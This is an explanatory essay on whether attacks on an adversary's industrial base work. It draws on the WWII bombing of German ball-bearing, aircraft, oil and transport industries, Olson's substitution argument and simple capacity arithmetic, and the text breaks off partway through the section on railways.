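# Can a Country Be Beaten by Attacking Its Factories? Strategic Attacks on an Adversary's Industrial Base

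## How attacks on industry are supposed to work and how their effect is measured

A country at war can gain an advantage in weapons and supplies by producing more or by making its enemy produce less. Attacks on industry try to reduce the enemy's production by damaging its industrial base, which is the plants, suppliers, energy, transport and skilled workers it needs to make weapons and supply its forces. A sustained series of such attacks is called a counter-industrial campaign. Navies have waged these campaigns by blockade and air forces by bombing, and in recent decades states have also used long-range drones and cyberattacks. Scholars know the Allied bombing of Germany far better than any other case. The economic historian Mark Harrison traces most of what scholars in his field think they know to Germany's experience in the two world wars (Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century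 History and Strategy*).

*Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2025) explains that attacks on industry weaken an enemy's fighting power only later, because the tanks and aircraft it already has can be destroyed only by direct attack. An attacker who expects to win within weeks therefore has no reason to attack factories. In a long war of attrition, however, the enemy's future supply may matter as much as the current battle. *Economic Warfare and Sanctions Since 1688* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2026) draws on three centuries of cases and concludes that success requires time and fighting forces that press the enemy while the economic damage accumulates. It also finds that attackers commonly underestimated how much their targets could bear.

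### From a damaged plant to a weaker army

A counter-industrial campaign is supposed to weaken an enemy's forces through a chain of causes. A strike damages a plant and lowers its capacity, the most it could produce using everything in working order. Lower capacity reduces output, which is what the plant actually produces. Lower output drains the stocks of parts, fuel and finished weapons between the factory and the front. When those stocks run low, the forces receive less than they lose and begin to shrink. Any of these steps can fail. A plant with idle machines can lose some of them and produce as much as before, a country with full depots can manage for months without new deliveries, and a government can make up shortages by taking supplies from civilians.

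A small group of American economists in London worked out the last part of the chain in early 1943. They belonged to the Enemy Objectives Unit, which advised the US bomber forces on targets, and one of them later described their method (Rostow, in *The Beginnings of Air Targeting*). They treated the enemy's strength in any weapon as a pool. Production and repair fill it, losses drain it, and the ratio of the pool to the monthly losses shows how quickly a halt in production would tell. Their estimates for Germany were rough:

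| Item | First-line strength | Monthly losses | Months to turn over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 2,000 | 650 | 3 |
| Bombers | 2,400 | 550 | 4 |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Submarines | 300 | 6 | 50 |
| Army trucks | 400,000 | 8,000 | 50 |

The unit concluded from figures like these that bombers should attack aircraft production, because aircraft were replaced quickly, and that a durable fleet such as the submarines should be reduced by sinking more of them. It also calculated that, even on optimistic assumptions, stopping all German ball bearing production would take five months to halve first-line fighter strength and nine months to halve tank strength. Combat losses alone would have halved the fighter force in about a month and a half. Most of the delay after a halt in production came from stocks and from parts already moving through the factories.

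The unit eventually judged every proposed target by how large the effect would be, how soon it would reach the front, how long it would last, and how much of it would be military rather than merely economic (Rostow, in *Waging Economic Warfare From London*). These tests can conflict. In Washington, a parallel group, the Committee of Operations Analysts, had to choose between German aircraft engine works and the plants that assembled finished fighters. The engine works would need six months or more to recover, while some assembly plants might be running again after one month. But the Germans could use engines already built to complete more than 500 fighters before the loss of the engine works reduced production. The committee gave priority to the assembly plants, according to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

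### The industrial web and Olson's reply

Both groups inherited an idea from the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army trained its air officers between the wars. The army expected the school to teach the support of ground troops, but the airmen there developed a doctrine of paralysing an enemy's industry from the air (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Tactical School*, 2003). Their "industrial web theory" held that the parts of a modern war economy depend on one another so closely that precise strikes on a few of them could make the whole collapse (Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*). In 1933 staff and students began looking for the railway yards and bridges whose loss would disrupt a country's whole transport system (*Airpower in 20th Century*). Some lecturers also tried to link industrial damage to effects on the army and the population, though From Balloons to Drones' *The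 Strategic Triangle* finds critical flaws in that reasoning.

The theory depends on bottlenecks, which are products or processes that many weapons require, that few plants supply and that are hard to replace. If they exist, a small bomber force can have the same effect as a very large one. The Committee of Operations Analysts told its superiors in March 1943 that destroying about sixty targets, and keeping them out of action, would gravely impair the German and Italian war effort and might paralyse it.

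Mancur Olson, an American economist, attacked this reasoning in a 1962 article on the choice of bombing targets and a 1963 book on British food supplies in wartime. He started from the raids on Germany's ball-bearing factories, which destroyed a great deal of capacity with little visible effect on weapons output. He attributed this to substitution, which means replacing a lost input with stocks, imports, other materials, redesign or goods taken from less urgent uses. Every good has many uses, and only some of them are vital, so a necessity is a type of use rather than a type of good, as a VoxEU column on Olson's work explains. Suppose that weapons take 40% of a country's bearings, and that pumps, farm machines and office equipment take the rest. The country can then lose half its supply without reducing weapons output, provided that the government can direct what remains. Planners who assumed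 that every industry needs a fixed number of bearings per unit of output had ruled out this possibility.

Britain's food supply was Olson's other case. Before the Second World War the country imported more than three-quarters of its wheat and flour, fats, butter, cheese and sugar. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half the rate of the war's first nine months. Yet calories per person stayed roughly constant, and the government never rationed bread or potatoes during the war. Farmers ploughed up grassland, and people ate less meat and sugar. Britain was rich and had plenty of inessential consumption to give up, while several poorer countries went hungry even though they had grown nearly all their own food before the war.

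Olson did not conclude that such attacks were useless. Substitution works best when the economy is wealthy and the interruption is partial, and he gave German synthetic fuel in 1944 as a case where substitutes ran out. Even when substitution works, it uses up resources. In the version that Broadberry and Harrison build on his work, a country absorbs the first blow by drawing on stocks and cutting marginal uses. It has smaller reserves and fewer easy savings when the second comes, so each round does more harm than the last, and civilians bear the burden until they can bear no more. Preparation can make this worse. Germany, Italy and Japan cut their dependence on imports before the war, but they cut the imports that were easy to replace. They still needed oil, ores and other things they could not produce at home, so losing one more shipload hurt them more than it would have before.

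Bottlenecks can exist, but a product with few suppliers is not necessarily one. An attacker also has to know how much of the product goes to vital uses, how large the stocks are, and how soon engineers could design around a shortage.

### A simple model of lost capacity

Suppose an attacker makes n successful strikes a month, and each disables a share s of the enemy's capacity for T months. At any moment the strikes of the last T months are still in effect, so the share of capacity offline is about n × s × T. To take invented numbers, if ten strikes a month each disable 2% of capacity for a month and a half, the share offline is about 10 × 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.30, or 30%.

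That figure assumes that the attacker never wastes a strike on a plant that is already down. If the industry consists of fifty equal plants and the strikes land at random, the chance that a given plant has escaped all fifteen recent strikes is 0.98 to the power of 15, or 74%, so about 26% of capacity is offline. Doubling the strikes to twenty a month raises the loss to 45%, which is less than double. The loss is also temporary, because every plant is running again within T months of the last strike.

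The loss of output also depends on slack, the capacity that stood idle before the attack. If the country had been using 80% of its capacity, a loss of 26 points leaves it with 74, and output falls from 80 to 74, or by 7.5%. If the attacker had managed only five strikes a month, or the defender had learned to repair plants in half the time, about 14% of capacity would have been offline and output need not have fallen. Stocks delay the effect on the armed forces. If the forces use everything the industry makes and the depots hold 30 units, a shortfall of 6 units a month takes five months to empty them, so a campaign that stops after four months has no effect at the front.

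Industries often have more spare capacity than the people who run them believe. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, when American planners asked railway experts how much of the US network the country could lose in wartime, they said the system was already strained and any cut would be serious. Further study put the tolerable loss at almost a third. German factories also had spare capacity. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), the official US study of the bombing's results, much of German industry worked a single shift throughout the war, and managers could replace wrecked machines with others that had stood idle or partly idle.

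The model's main weakness is that it treats all capacity as alike, but it does show that the disagreement is about the size of s. The industrial web theory in effect claims that s is very large for a few well-chosen targets. Olson replies that the defender soon makes it smaller. Dispersal, which means splitting production among many smaller sites, also reduces s. Hardening, which means protecting plants with walls, nets, spare parts, air defence or burial underground, reduces the number of successful strikes or how long repairs take.

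### The arithmetic of parity

The damage an attacker needs to do depends on the gap it wants to close. If the rival produces R times as much as the attacker, reaching parity means destroying a share 1 − 1/R of the rival's output, which is 50% when R is 2, 67% when R is 3 and 90% when R is 10. The attacker can also close the gap by producing more. Against a rival with twice its output, it can reach parity by doubling its own production or by halving the rival's.

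Rivals also retaliate. If the rival loses a share f of its output and the attacker loses a share g, the ratio of the rival's output to the attacker's changes from R to R(1 − f)/(1 − g). For example, if a rival with three times the attacker's output loses 30% and the attacker loses 10%, the ratio falls from 3 to 2.3. The ratio stays the same if both lose the same share, but the smaller producer ends up worse off if both lose the same quantity. If the attacker makes 100 units, the rival makes 300, and each destroys 20 of the other's, the ratio rises from 3 to 3.5. An out-produced state that starts such a contest therefore has to do much more damage than it suffers, and it needs strong defences as much as it needs bombers or missiles.

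Targets are also likely to retaliate. Broadberry and Harrison found that attackers tended to expect their target to give in or endure the damage, but that targets seldom did either. Instead, targets struck at the attacker's trade, found new suppliers, seized territory that had what they lacked, or escalated in the hope of winning before the shortages began.

### Why the losses are hard to measure

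An attacker's most reliable figures are for the weapons it has sent, but these are a poor guide to the damage done. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey calculated that only about 20% of the bombs American crews aimed at precision targets in Europe fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Counts of successful strikes are a better measure than tonnage, but they still tend to be too high. Crews and commanders have reasons to report success, and a photograph of a burnt roof does not show whether the machine tools underneath still work.

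Estimates of "capacity hit" can overstate the damage. They usually count a plant's entire rated capacity, even if the strike stopped only one unit for a week, and adding them up over a year includes plants that have long since reopened. The figures in circulation for Russian oil refineries may be inflated for these reasons. Even a correct figure for capacity offline is a poor guide to lost output without knowing how much spare capacity was available.

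Output figures can also mislead, because the effect of attacks should be measured against what the country would have produced without them. Suppose an industry making 100 units a month would have reached 180 within a year without the attacks, but reaches only 140. Its output has risen by 40%, yet the attacks have reduced it by 22% from what it would have been. Nobody can observe the 180, so it has to be estimated. Albert Speer, Germany's wartime armaments minister, told his interrogators that production in 1944 would have been 30 to 40% higher without the bombing. Harrison questions the factual basis for such claims and the motives behind them, since a minister who has lost a war may well prefer to blame the bombing.

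The British bombing survey found better ways to estimate what Germany would have produced without the bombing. It compared 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that had largely escaped, from April 1943 to June 1944. Output rose in both groups, but ended up 13.7% lower in the bombed towns. War production fell short by only 6%, because the authorities had pushed most of the loss onto civilian industry. The survey also estimated the potential output of every plant in the specialised war industries and compared the total with what those plants made. The comparison of towns misses any harm that spread to the whole economy, as Harrison and Voth (2024) point out in *War of attrition*, and it would exaggerate the damage if managers moved orders from bombed towns to safe ones. Potential output is itself an estimate, and Solly Zuckerman, who ran the survey, had argued during the war for bombing railways,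 which may have biased his judgement. Still, the 6% figure deserves more trust than Speer's recollection.

Even good production statistics can overstate military supply. The German index of weapons output gave most weight to large finished items such as tanks and aircraft, and it kept rising while spare parts grew scarcer and the weapons less reliable. Finished weapons may also never reach a fighting unit. In one case that Harrison takes from the American survey, the production figures counted 1,000 aircraft from a German factory, although Allied attacks destroyed all but 92 of them on the airfield after the air force had accepted them.

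## German weapons factories, 1943–44: output rose under bombing

In July 1944 Germany produced about three times as many weapons as at the start of 1942, although British and American aircraft had bombed its cities and factories for much of that time. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the source of most of the evidence, reached a more complicated conclusion than the common view that this increase proves the bombing failed.

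### The Survey and the dispute over its findings

The US Secretary of War set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey on 3 November 1944 at President Roosevelt's direction, with the insurance executive Franklin D'Olier as chairman. According to its *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), more than a thousand staff followed close behind the Allied armies, inspected several hundred plants, cities and areas, and questioned nearly all the surviving German leaders. They searched for production records in safe-deposit boxes, private houses and caves, and found some in a hen house and others in coffins. But they could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory, and their witnesses had reputations to protect. The Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) notes that every senior official the aviation specialists questioned tried to blame somebody else for the German air force's defeat.

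John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist who directed the study of the bombing's overall economic effects, clashed with air force officers who thought air power had been decisive. According to the article *Strategic Bombing Survey (Europe)*, he had to fight hard to prevent a rewrite of the report that would have hidden the essential points. He later wrote that he had defended the report "with a maximum of arrogance and a minimum of tact". The published summary calls Allied air power decisive in Western Europe, but concludes that British raids on cities before the autumn of 1944 did not substantially affect German war production.

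The two findings are compatible because most of the bombs fell late. The Allies dropped 150,700 tons on Germany in the whole of 1943 and 481,400 tons in the second half of 1944 alone. Phillip Meilinger, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS’ Eye on Europe* (2011), defends the bombing on these grounds, arguing that the offensive did not really begin until the spring of 1944 and that output of nearly every major commodity was falling steeply by that summer. His defence does not fit the aircraft industry, whose monthly output doubled between February and July 1944, while American bombers dropped more than half of all the tonnage they ever aimed at its plants.

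### Why arms output could grow

The usual measure of German weapons output is an index that German officials compiled during the war, with the average for January and February 1942 set at 100. The aircraft figures below come from the Survey's Aircraft Division.

| Year | Arms index, monthly average | Aircraft of all types | Combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 98 | 11,776 | 8,082 |
| 1942 | 142 | 15,556 | 11,752 |
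| 1943 | 222 | 25,527 | 20,327 |
| 1944 | 277 | 39,807 | 35,394 |

The index peaked in July 1944 at 322, or at 330 in the version that the economic historian Adam Tooze uses in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006). Monthly production of tanks and other armoured vehicles kept rising, from 1,616 in August to 1,854 in December, the highest figure of the war. Factories built 14,000 of these vehicles between October 1943 and July 1944, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that they would have built only several hundred more without the bombing.

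Counting aircraft exaggerates the growth, because Germany was switching from large bombers to small fighters. Fighters made up 18% of the airframe weight that factories produced in December 1942 and 72% two years later. Still, from February to July 1944 monthly output rose by 98% in airframe weight, compared with 109% in number of aircraft.

The Survey attributed the increase to how little Germany had mobilised at first. Hitler had planned for short campaigns, and in September 1941 he was so sure of victory over the Soviet Union that he ordered large cuts in war production. In 1940 and 1941 Germany generally made fewer arms than Britain. The order for all-out production came only after the defeat at Moscow. Even then, much of industry ran a single shift, few additional women entered the factories, and the average working week stayed shorter than Britain's. The aircraft industry had at least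 twice the plant and equipment it needed to build what the air force wanted.

Tooze doubts that Speer worked a miracle of efficiency as armaments minister. In an interview about Speer's record, Rees and Tooze discussed more ordinary causes of the rise in output: long production runs lowered costs, workers got better with practice, and Speer ruthlessly moved resources into whichever programme had priority that month.

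If arms output grew because factories had slack, an attacker could destroy many machines that the factories didn't need. If it grew because scarce steel and labour were concentrated on favoured programmes, an attack on the steel supply could stop the growth.

### The ball-bearing raids on Schweinfurt

Ball bearings looked like a bottleneck because aircraft, tanks and trucks all needed them, and plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. On 17 August 1943 the US Eighth Air Force sent 200 B-17 bombers to Schweinfurt and lost 36 of them. The bombs severely damaged the town's plants, which in September made only 35% as many bearings as before.

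On 14 October another 228 bombers attacked and again damaged the plants severely. German fighters waited to attack until the bombers had flown beyond the range of their escorts. Fighters and anti-aircraft fire destroyed 62 bombers, or 27% of the force, and damaged 138 more. At that loss rate, little more than half of a force would be left after two raids. The Americans therefore stopped flying deep into Germany without escorts and did not return to Schweinfurt for four months.

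During the pause, German officials appointed a commissioner with unlimited priority for men and materials, who began to disperse the bearing industry. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, or none. Plants that the bombers had missed raised their output. The bombs had also damaged buildings far more than the machine tools inside them. Bearing production was back at its old level by the autumn of 1944, despite further raids.

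Aircraft and engine makers had such large stocks of bearings, and so many parts already in production, that the shortage never reduced the number of finished aircraft the air force received. Investigators found no measurable effect on any essential war production. Olson developed his account of substitution from this case. American commanders misjudged the effect of the bombing at the time because, as *The Army Air Forces in World War II* explains, bearing production did not fall in proportion to the visible damage.

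Speer claimed after the war that continuous attacks on the bearing plants would have critically weakened arms production within two months and halted it within four. Nobody can check this because the Allies never tried a sustained campaign. They dropped only about 12,000 tons of bombs on the industry, half of one per cent of their total in the air war. In 1943 they were losing bombers too fast to mount such a campaign, and by the time they had long-range escorts, the Germans had had months to disperse production and redesign equipment.

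### Big Week

The campaign against aircraft plants began in the summer of 1943 and at first had more success. That year the Allies dropped about 5,100 tons of bombs on 14 plants. The German air force accepted 1,050 Messerschmitt 109s and Focke-Wulf 190s, its two main fighters, in July but only 560 in December. Bomb damage caused part of the fall. Manufacturers also lost output by moving their plants out of danger, and bad weather delayed the test flights each aircraft had to pass before acceptance.

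The main attack came on 20–25 February 1944, later called Big Week. American bombers now had escorts all the way to their targets, above all the new long-range P-51 Mustang. They dropped 3,636 tons on aircraft factories and hit 23 airframe plants and three engine plants. Karl Otto Saur, the official who took charge of fighter production that month, estimated that bombing had damaged three-quarters of the main airframe factories by 1 March. At the worst-hit plants, the bombs had damaged 75% of the buildings but only 30% of the machines and tools.

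The air force nevertheless accepted more aircraft in March than in January. Monthly output of single-engine fighters doubled from 1,315 in January to 2,627 in July. Allied intelligence missed this increase almost completely, estimating that Germany made 655 single-engine fighters a month in the first half of 1944, when the true average was 1,581. Its analysts relied heavily on aerial photographs, and postwar inspections showed that over 60% of their estimates of equipment damage in airframe plants had been poor.

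Saur ran the recovery through a new body, the Fighter Staff, which brought together the Air Ministry and Speer's organisation. It imposed a 72-hour week, put factories on double shifts, and gave productive workers extra meat, cigarettes and cognac. It also threatened managers with the Dachau concentration camp and drove foreign workers and prisoners with great brutality. By the summer of 1944, according to *The Wages of Destruction*, about 35% of the output credited to Messerschmitt's Regensburg factory came from subcontractors run by the SS. Many of the prisoners came from the Flossenbürg camp, which, together with its satellite camps, killed at least 20,000 people.

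Saur told his American interrogators that the Fighter Staff had revolutionised the industry. Tooze rejects this, because even the simplest fighter took six months to make, from raw material to finished aircraft, so most of the increase up to July must have come from decisions taken before the Fighter Staff existed. In 1943 the Air Ministry had obtained more than half a million additional workers and begun to expand engine production. Tooze accuses the Survey's interrogators of believing Saur, but the Aircraft Division's final report largely supports his own view. The division's analysts traced the surge to programmes that the ministry had approved in August and October 1943. They added that the autumn raids had hit final assembly and left a surplus of finished parts, which the Fighter Staff then turned into aircraft. Big Week interrupted an expansion already under way, so the fact that the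 expansion continued does not mean that the bombs did no harm.

Several German leaders said after the war that the Allies should have attacked engine plants. Speer claimed that if they had begun there, "we would have been finished". There were fewer engine plants than airframe plants, and they had less spare capacity and depended on precision machine tools. William Werner, who ran engine production, agreed that the plants were important but doubted that the Allies could have destroyed them. Many stood in reinforced concrete buildings, which the usual 500-pound bombs did not seriously damage. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that engines were the better target for a long campaign, but that airframe plants were a sensible choice for reducing the number of fighters available in June 1944, when the Allies planned to invade France.

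### The price of dispersal

Germany had built its aircraft industry with some protection against bombing. Most plants stood outside the cities and spread their work over several buildings, and at least two plants usually made each major assembly. Focke-Wulf began moving production east of Berlin after British raids on Bremen in 1940 and 1941. The government did not order a general dispersal until February 1944, partly because manufacturers had warned that it would be inefficient.

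Saur planned to split 27 main airframe plants into 729 small ones, and about 300 of the small plants were in use by the end of the war. Engine makers spread production from 51 plants to 249 sites between April and August 1944. The most successful sites were wooden workshops hidden in forests. At Horgau, near Augsburg, 845 people worked under green roofs and overhanging trees, making wings and other sections for the Messerschmitt 262 jet. The finished jets used the motorway as a runway. Allied intelligence never found the exact location of any forest factory.

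Underground plants were safer from bombing but much harder to build. Messerschmitt compared a forest factory with a tunnel. The forest factory took two months to build, cost 700,000 Reichsmarks and had more than twice the tunnel's working space. The tunnel cost more than 4 million and was still unfinished after ten months. In a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, where Daimler-Benz made engine parts, damp damaged the machine tools and falling rock killed workers. Air attacks still disrupted production there, because the mine depended on power lines, a water plant and roads on the surface.

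Every move also reduced output. Junkers reported spending about 50 million Reichsmarks on dispersal and losing three months of engine production when it moved into the tunnels at Nordhausen. Karl Frydag, who directed airframe production, estimated that dispersal required 20% more workers, many of them to transport and inspect parts and chase late deliveries. Scattered plants needed more managers than the industry had, and tool-makers could not equip so many small workshops at once. American aircraft workers had been 20 to 40% more productive than German ones from 1941 to 1943. In 1944 their lead grew to about 110%, which the Survey attributed mainly to bombing, although American productivity was also rising fast.

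Dispersal also made the industry dependent on transport. Wings, fuselages and engines might now come from workshops hundreds of miles apart, and final assembly stopped if any of them failed to arrive. This was expensive but tolerable while the railways worked. When the Allies shifted their bombing to the railways in the autumn of 1944, assembly plants ran out of parts even though bombers could no longer find the plants themselves. The Survey still judged that without dispersal the industry would have lost at least as many aircraft to direct attack.

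### What Germany might have produced without the bombing

By comparing output with Germany's own production programmes, the Aircraft Division estimated that bombing reduced production by about 18,500 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when factories reported making 53,000. Fighters made up nearly four-fifths of the shortfall. The division attributed about half of the shortfall to damaged airframe plants and half to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. On these figures, output would have been 35% higher without the bombing, which matches Speer's claim of 30 to 40% for armaments as a whole. But both estimates depend on what German officials had hoped or claimed they could make.

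The estimated shortfall depends heavily on which programme is used as the baseline. The October 1943 programme called for 5,404 aircraft in July 1944. A December revision lowered this to 4,811 because Hitler wanted materials for a heavy bomber and cut the fighter targets. Factories delivered 4,007, which was 26% below the first target and 17% below the second. The division's baseline joins segments of successive programmes, and its own report calls the last few programmes of 1944 "fantasy". Frydag thought that industry could have met the targets without the bombing, but Saur and his experts had called the October targets unachievable when the Air Ministry first proposed them. The 18,500 figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the number of aircraft that bombing prevented than as a count.

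Between March and July 1943, the British air force repeatedly attacked the Ruhr, the centre of German coal mining and steelmaking. Tooze thinks historians have greatly underestimated the effect of these raids, which he discussed in a second interview with Rees. He argues that steel output became unpredictable and began to fall, and that arms production stopped growing just as the American war economy reached full speed. HistoryNet's summary of his book gives a steel shortfall of 400,000 tons a month and describes a crisis in the supply of steel components.

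The arms index supports him on the timing. It more than doubled from 103 in January 1942 to 216 in March 1943, then rose only 7%, to 231, by February 1944. The cause is harder to establish. The Survey's records show that Ruhr steel production fell by about 10% during the attacks and did not fully recover that year. Steelmakers blamed more of the loss on air-raid alerts, which interrupted work, than on damage.

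A tenth of the Ruhr's pre-war capacity was only about 130,000 tons a month, so most of the 400,000-ton shortfall must have been losses elsewhere or growth that planners had expected but did not get. The Survey's investigators also attributed much of Germany's steel shortage to poor allocation, civilian construction and hoarding by manufacturers. If they were right, better control of the available steel could have covered part of the loss. American raids on fighter plants were also holding down the index in the second half of 1943.

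Arms output began to grow again in 1944 under much heavier bombing, but this is weak evidence against Tooze. Aircraft accounted for two-thirds of the increase, and they use far less steel than tanks or ammunition do. Speer also admitted in June 1944 that he had shifted capacity from tank production to aircraft. The raids on the Ruhr very probably contributed to the halt in growth in 1943, though nobody can say how much growth they prevented.

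Tooze goes further and suggests that the British had the German war economy "by the throat" that summer and let it go by switching their bombing to Berlin. Officials in Speer's ministry expected more raids on the Ruhr to cripple production that winter. The result would have depended on how well German defences and repair crews coped, and elsewhere they had coped better than expected.

Some commentators argue that bombing strengthened the German war effort, because the raids of 1943 helped Speer persuade Hitler to mobilise the economy fully. Freeman, Lewin and Mason, who report this view, find no consensus on how far bombing held Germany back. The fighter programme gives the commentators' argument some support, since the Air Ministry drew up its ambitious plan for the autumn of 1943 soon after British bombers had devastated Hamburg, although the plan was for weapons to defend Germany against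 bombers.

### Air defence and the German fighter force

Much of the extra output therefore went to defending Germany against the bombing. An arms index counts an anti-aircraft gun in the Ruhr the same as a gun facing the Red Army. Germany protected its cities and factories with guns, crews, radar and ammunition that it could have used at the front. In the summer of 1944 it also cancelled most bomber production to make more fighters, which left the army with less air support while the production figures kept rising.

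How much this diversion mattered depends on what Germany would otherwise have done with the resources. The Survey's summary judged the diversion from essential production to be modest until the last months of the war, because the economy had so much spare capacity. But that judgement is about factories, and Germany was short of gun crews and fighter pilots even when it had enough machine tools.

The attackers diverted resources too. The United States spent $9.2 billion on heavy bombers for all theatres, about 5% of its spending on armaments, according to Meilinger. Britain devoted 40 to 50% of its war production to its air forces. Each country lost more than 79,000 airmen in the air war against Germany. The Allies could sustain this effort more easily than Germany could, because Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States together made 3.7 combat aircraft for every German one in 1944.

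Germany's fighter losses can be counted directly, without estimating what might have happened otherwise. In early 1944 American commanders told their escort pilots to seek out German fighters instead of staying close to the bombers. Germany lost a third of its fighters and a fifth of its fighter crews in February, more than half of its fighters in March, and between 40 and 50% in each of the next three months. Over the first five months of the year, as many German fighter pilots were killed or disabled as had been in the force at the start. Germany could replace the aircraft, but it could not train pilots fast enough to replace the experienced ones it lost. On the day of the Normandy landings the German air force flew 275 sorties in the west, compared with 14,000 by the Allies.

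As the Enemy Objectives Unit had expected, combat losses shrank the fighter force much faster than a halt in production could have. The raids on aircraft plants helped mainly by forcing German fighters into combat to defend the plants, though the bombing also destroyed finished aircraft on the ground. Raids on other valuable targets might have drawn the fighters up just as well. Without long-range escorts, the bombers would have suffered as they had over Schweinfurt.

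Fighter deliveries peaked in September 1944, when the air force accepted 3,375. Only a minority ever appeared in combat. The Survey's investigators suggested that the others might have been lost on the way to their units, destroyed on airfields, or grounded for lack of fuel and pilots, and that some might have existed only in the production figures. They questioned German generals and searched the records but could not establish which explanation was right.

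## Fuel, railways and shipping in Germany and Japan, 1944–45

German synthetic oil plants made 175,000 tons of aviation petrol in April 1944 but only 5,000 tons in September, the month in which deliveries of German fighters peaked. British and American bombers had failed to stop Germany building aircraft, but within five months they had deprived those aircraft of most of the fuel they needed. That autumn the bombers began to do similar damage to the German railways and canals. In the Pacific, American submarines, aircraft and mines were cutting Japan off from the oil, ore and coal its industry needed.

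### Synthetic oil and the Leuna plant

Germany was short of oil throughout the war, which limited its military operations even before the bombing. Its main source was thirteen synthetic-fuel plants, joined in 1944 by three more with a small output. These plants also made all of its aviation petrol, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. Romanian and Hungarian oilfields supplied about a quarter of its liquid fuel in 1943. American bombers raided the Romanian refineries at Ploesti that August, but they suffered heavy losses and had little lasting effect. Deliveries grew until the bombers returned in April 1944, and Soviet troops captured the refineries four months later.

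The first attacks on the synthetic fuel plants came on 12 and 28 May 1944. The main offensive had to wait until after the Normandy landings, because the invasion needed every available aircraft in England. By July the bombers had hit every major plant. Total output averaged 316,000 tons a month before the attacks, then fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September, a drop of 95%. Aviation petrol output fell to 30,000 tons in July and 5,000 in September. Production recovered somewhat in November and December but stayed far below its level before the attacks.

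The German government responded much as it had after the raids on Schweinfurt, by putting one man, Edmund Geilenberg, in charge of repairs and giving him priority for labour and materials. He used as many as 350,000 men to rebuild plants, disperse them and build new ones underground. His crews restarted production quickly, but this time the bombers attacked again as soon as the plants were running.

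Leuna, the largest of the plants, had a very effective smoke screen and the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe. Its records show how repair and attack alternated:

| Attacks in 1944 | Recovery before the next attack |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Partial production after about 10 days |
| 28 May | 75% of capacity by early July |
| 7 July | 53% of capacity by 19 July |
| 20 July | 35% of capacity by 27 July |
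| 28 and 29 July, then five more by 7 October | None until 14 October |
| 2 November (a small raid) | 28% of capacity by 20 November |

In July 1944 crews needed only two or three days to restart the Leuna plant, but they never had time to restore full production because the bombers returned after 13 days and then after eight. Six heavy raids in November and December did little damage because of bad weather. Leuna ran at about 15% of capacity from January until nearly the end of the war, and averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the last.

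Holding it at that level took 22 attacks, 6,552 bomber sorties and 18,328 tons of bombs, about 1.5 times the tonnage the Allies dropped on the entire German ball-bearing industry. According to Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production*, the whole oil campaign consisted of 651 attacks and 208,566 tons of bombs, of which only about 15% hit their targets. The campaign used about 8% of all the bombs the Allies dropped in the European war.

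### From the oil plants to the front

From May 1944 German forces used more oil than the country produced, and in about six months they had practically exhausted its stocks. In August the authorities cut the final running-in of new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour to save fuel. They also cut pilot training further, although the air force was already short of pilots.

When Germany attacked in the Ardennes on 16 December, it lacked the fuel to complete the operation and counted on capturing Allied stocks. It failed to capture them, and many armoured units lost their tanks when the petrol ran out. In February and March 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks against the Soviet bridgehead at Baranów on the Vistula. The tanks could not move for lack of fuel, and the Red Army overran them.

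The oil plants also made most of Germany's synthetic nitrogen, which went into explosives and fertiliser. Monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons in early 1944 to about 20,000 at the end of the year. At first officials protected the supply of explosives by taking nitrogen from agriculture, a substitution of the kind Olson described. Farmers were allotted 54% of the nitrogen for the 1943–44 crop year. The government planned to give them 25% the next year, but then gave them none.

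By the end of 1944 there was little nitrogen left to divert from farms, and the output of explosives began to fall. Methanol, another ingredient of high explosives, was also running short, and Germany eventually stopped making hexogen, one of the most powerful. Factories mixed rock salt into the explosive in shells to stretch the supply. Anti-aircraft crews had orders to fire only at aircraft that were attacking the installation they guarded, and only if they were sure of a hit.

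Synthetic rubber production also fell to a sixth of its wartime peak, partly because the largest rubber plant depended on hydrogen from Leuna. Even so, the Survey found no sign that the rubber shortage limited the German army before the war ended.

### Whether fuel was a better target or the bombers had improved

The oil campaign had many more bombers than the raids on Schweinfurt's ball-bearing plants. It also had long-range escorts, which those raids had lacked, and faced a weakened German fighter force. The Survey noted that a target attacked with poor results in 1943 might have yielded major returns a year later simply because the attack would have been much heavier. Part of the difference in results between the ball-bearing and oil campaigns therefore came from the greater strength of the attacking air force.

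Allied bombers attacked German tank plants heavily from August to October 1944, but production still rose to its wartime peak in December. By then the industry had expanded and dispersed, especially in engines and components. A synthetic oil plant, by contrast, was a huge complex of connected structures, and Geilenberg's programme to split up and bury such plants was still incomplete when the war ended.

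Trucks were also finished goods, but bombing did cut their production. Three factories built most of Germany's trucks. One raid on 6 August 1944 knocked out the Opel works at Brandenburg, which never recovered, and raids in September and October stopped production at Daimler-Benz. The third factory, Ford at Cologne, was not attacked, but bombing elsewhere cut off its supplies of components and electricity. By December, truck output was about 35% of the average for the first half of the year. The number of plants and how easily managers could split them up therefore seem to have mattered more than whether the plants made weapons or inputs.

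Electricity might have been a similar bottleneck, but the Allies never made it a target. They believed the German grid could replace power lost in one area with power from another. The Survey later found that this was wrong and that German officials had feared an attack on a system already short of capacity. Forty-five large power stations had almost 40% of the country's generating capacity. No campaign tested how quickly Germany could have repaired them, so the case for bombing them rests on the Survey's estimate.

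### Railways, canals and coal

Germany entered the war with an excellent railway system with spare capacity in its lines and yards. Canals and rivers carried another 21 to 26% of freight, while commercial road transport carried less than 3%. The railway had made no important preparations for air attack, but occasional raids before September 1944 did not seriously reduce the traffic it could handle.

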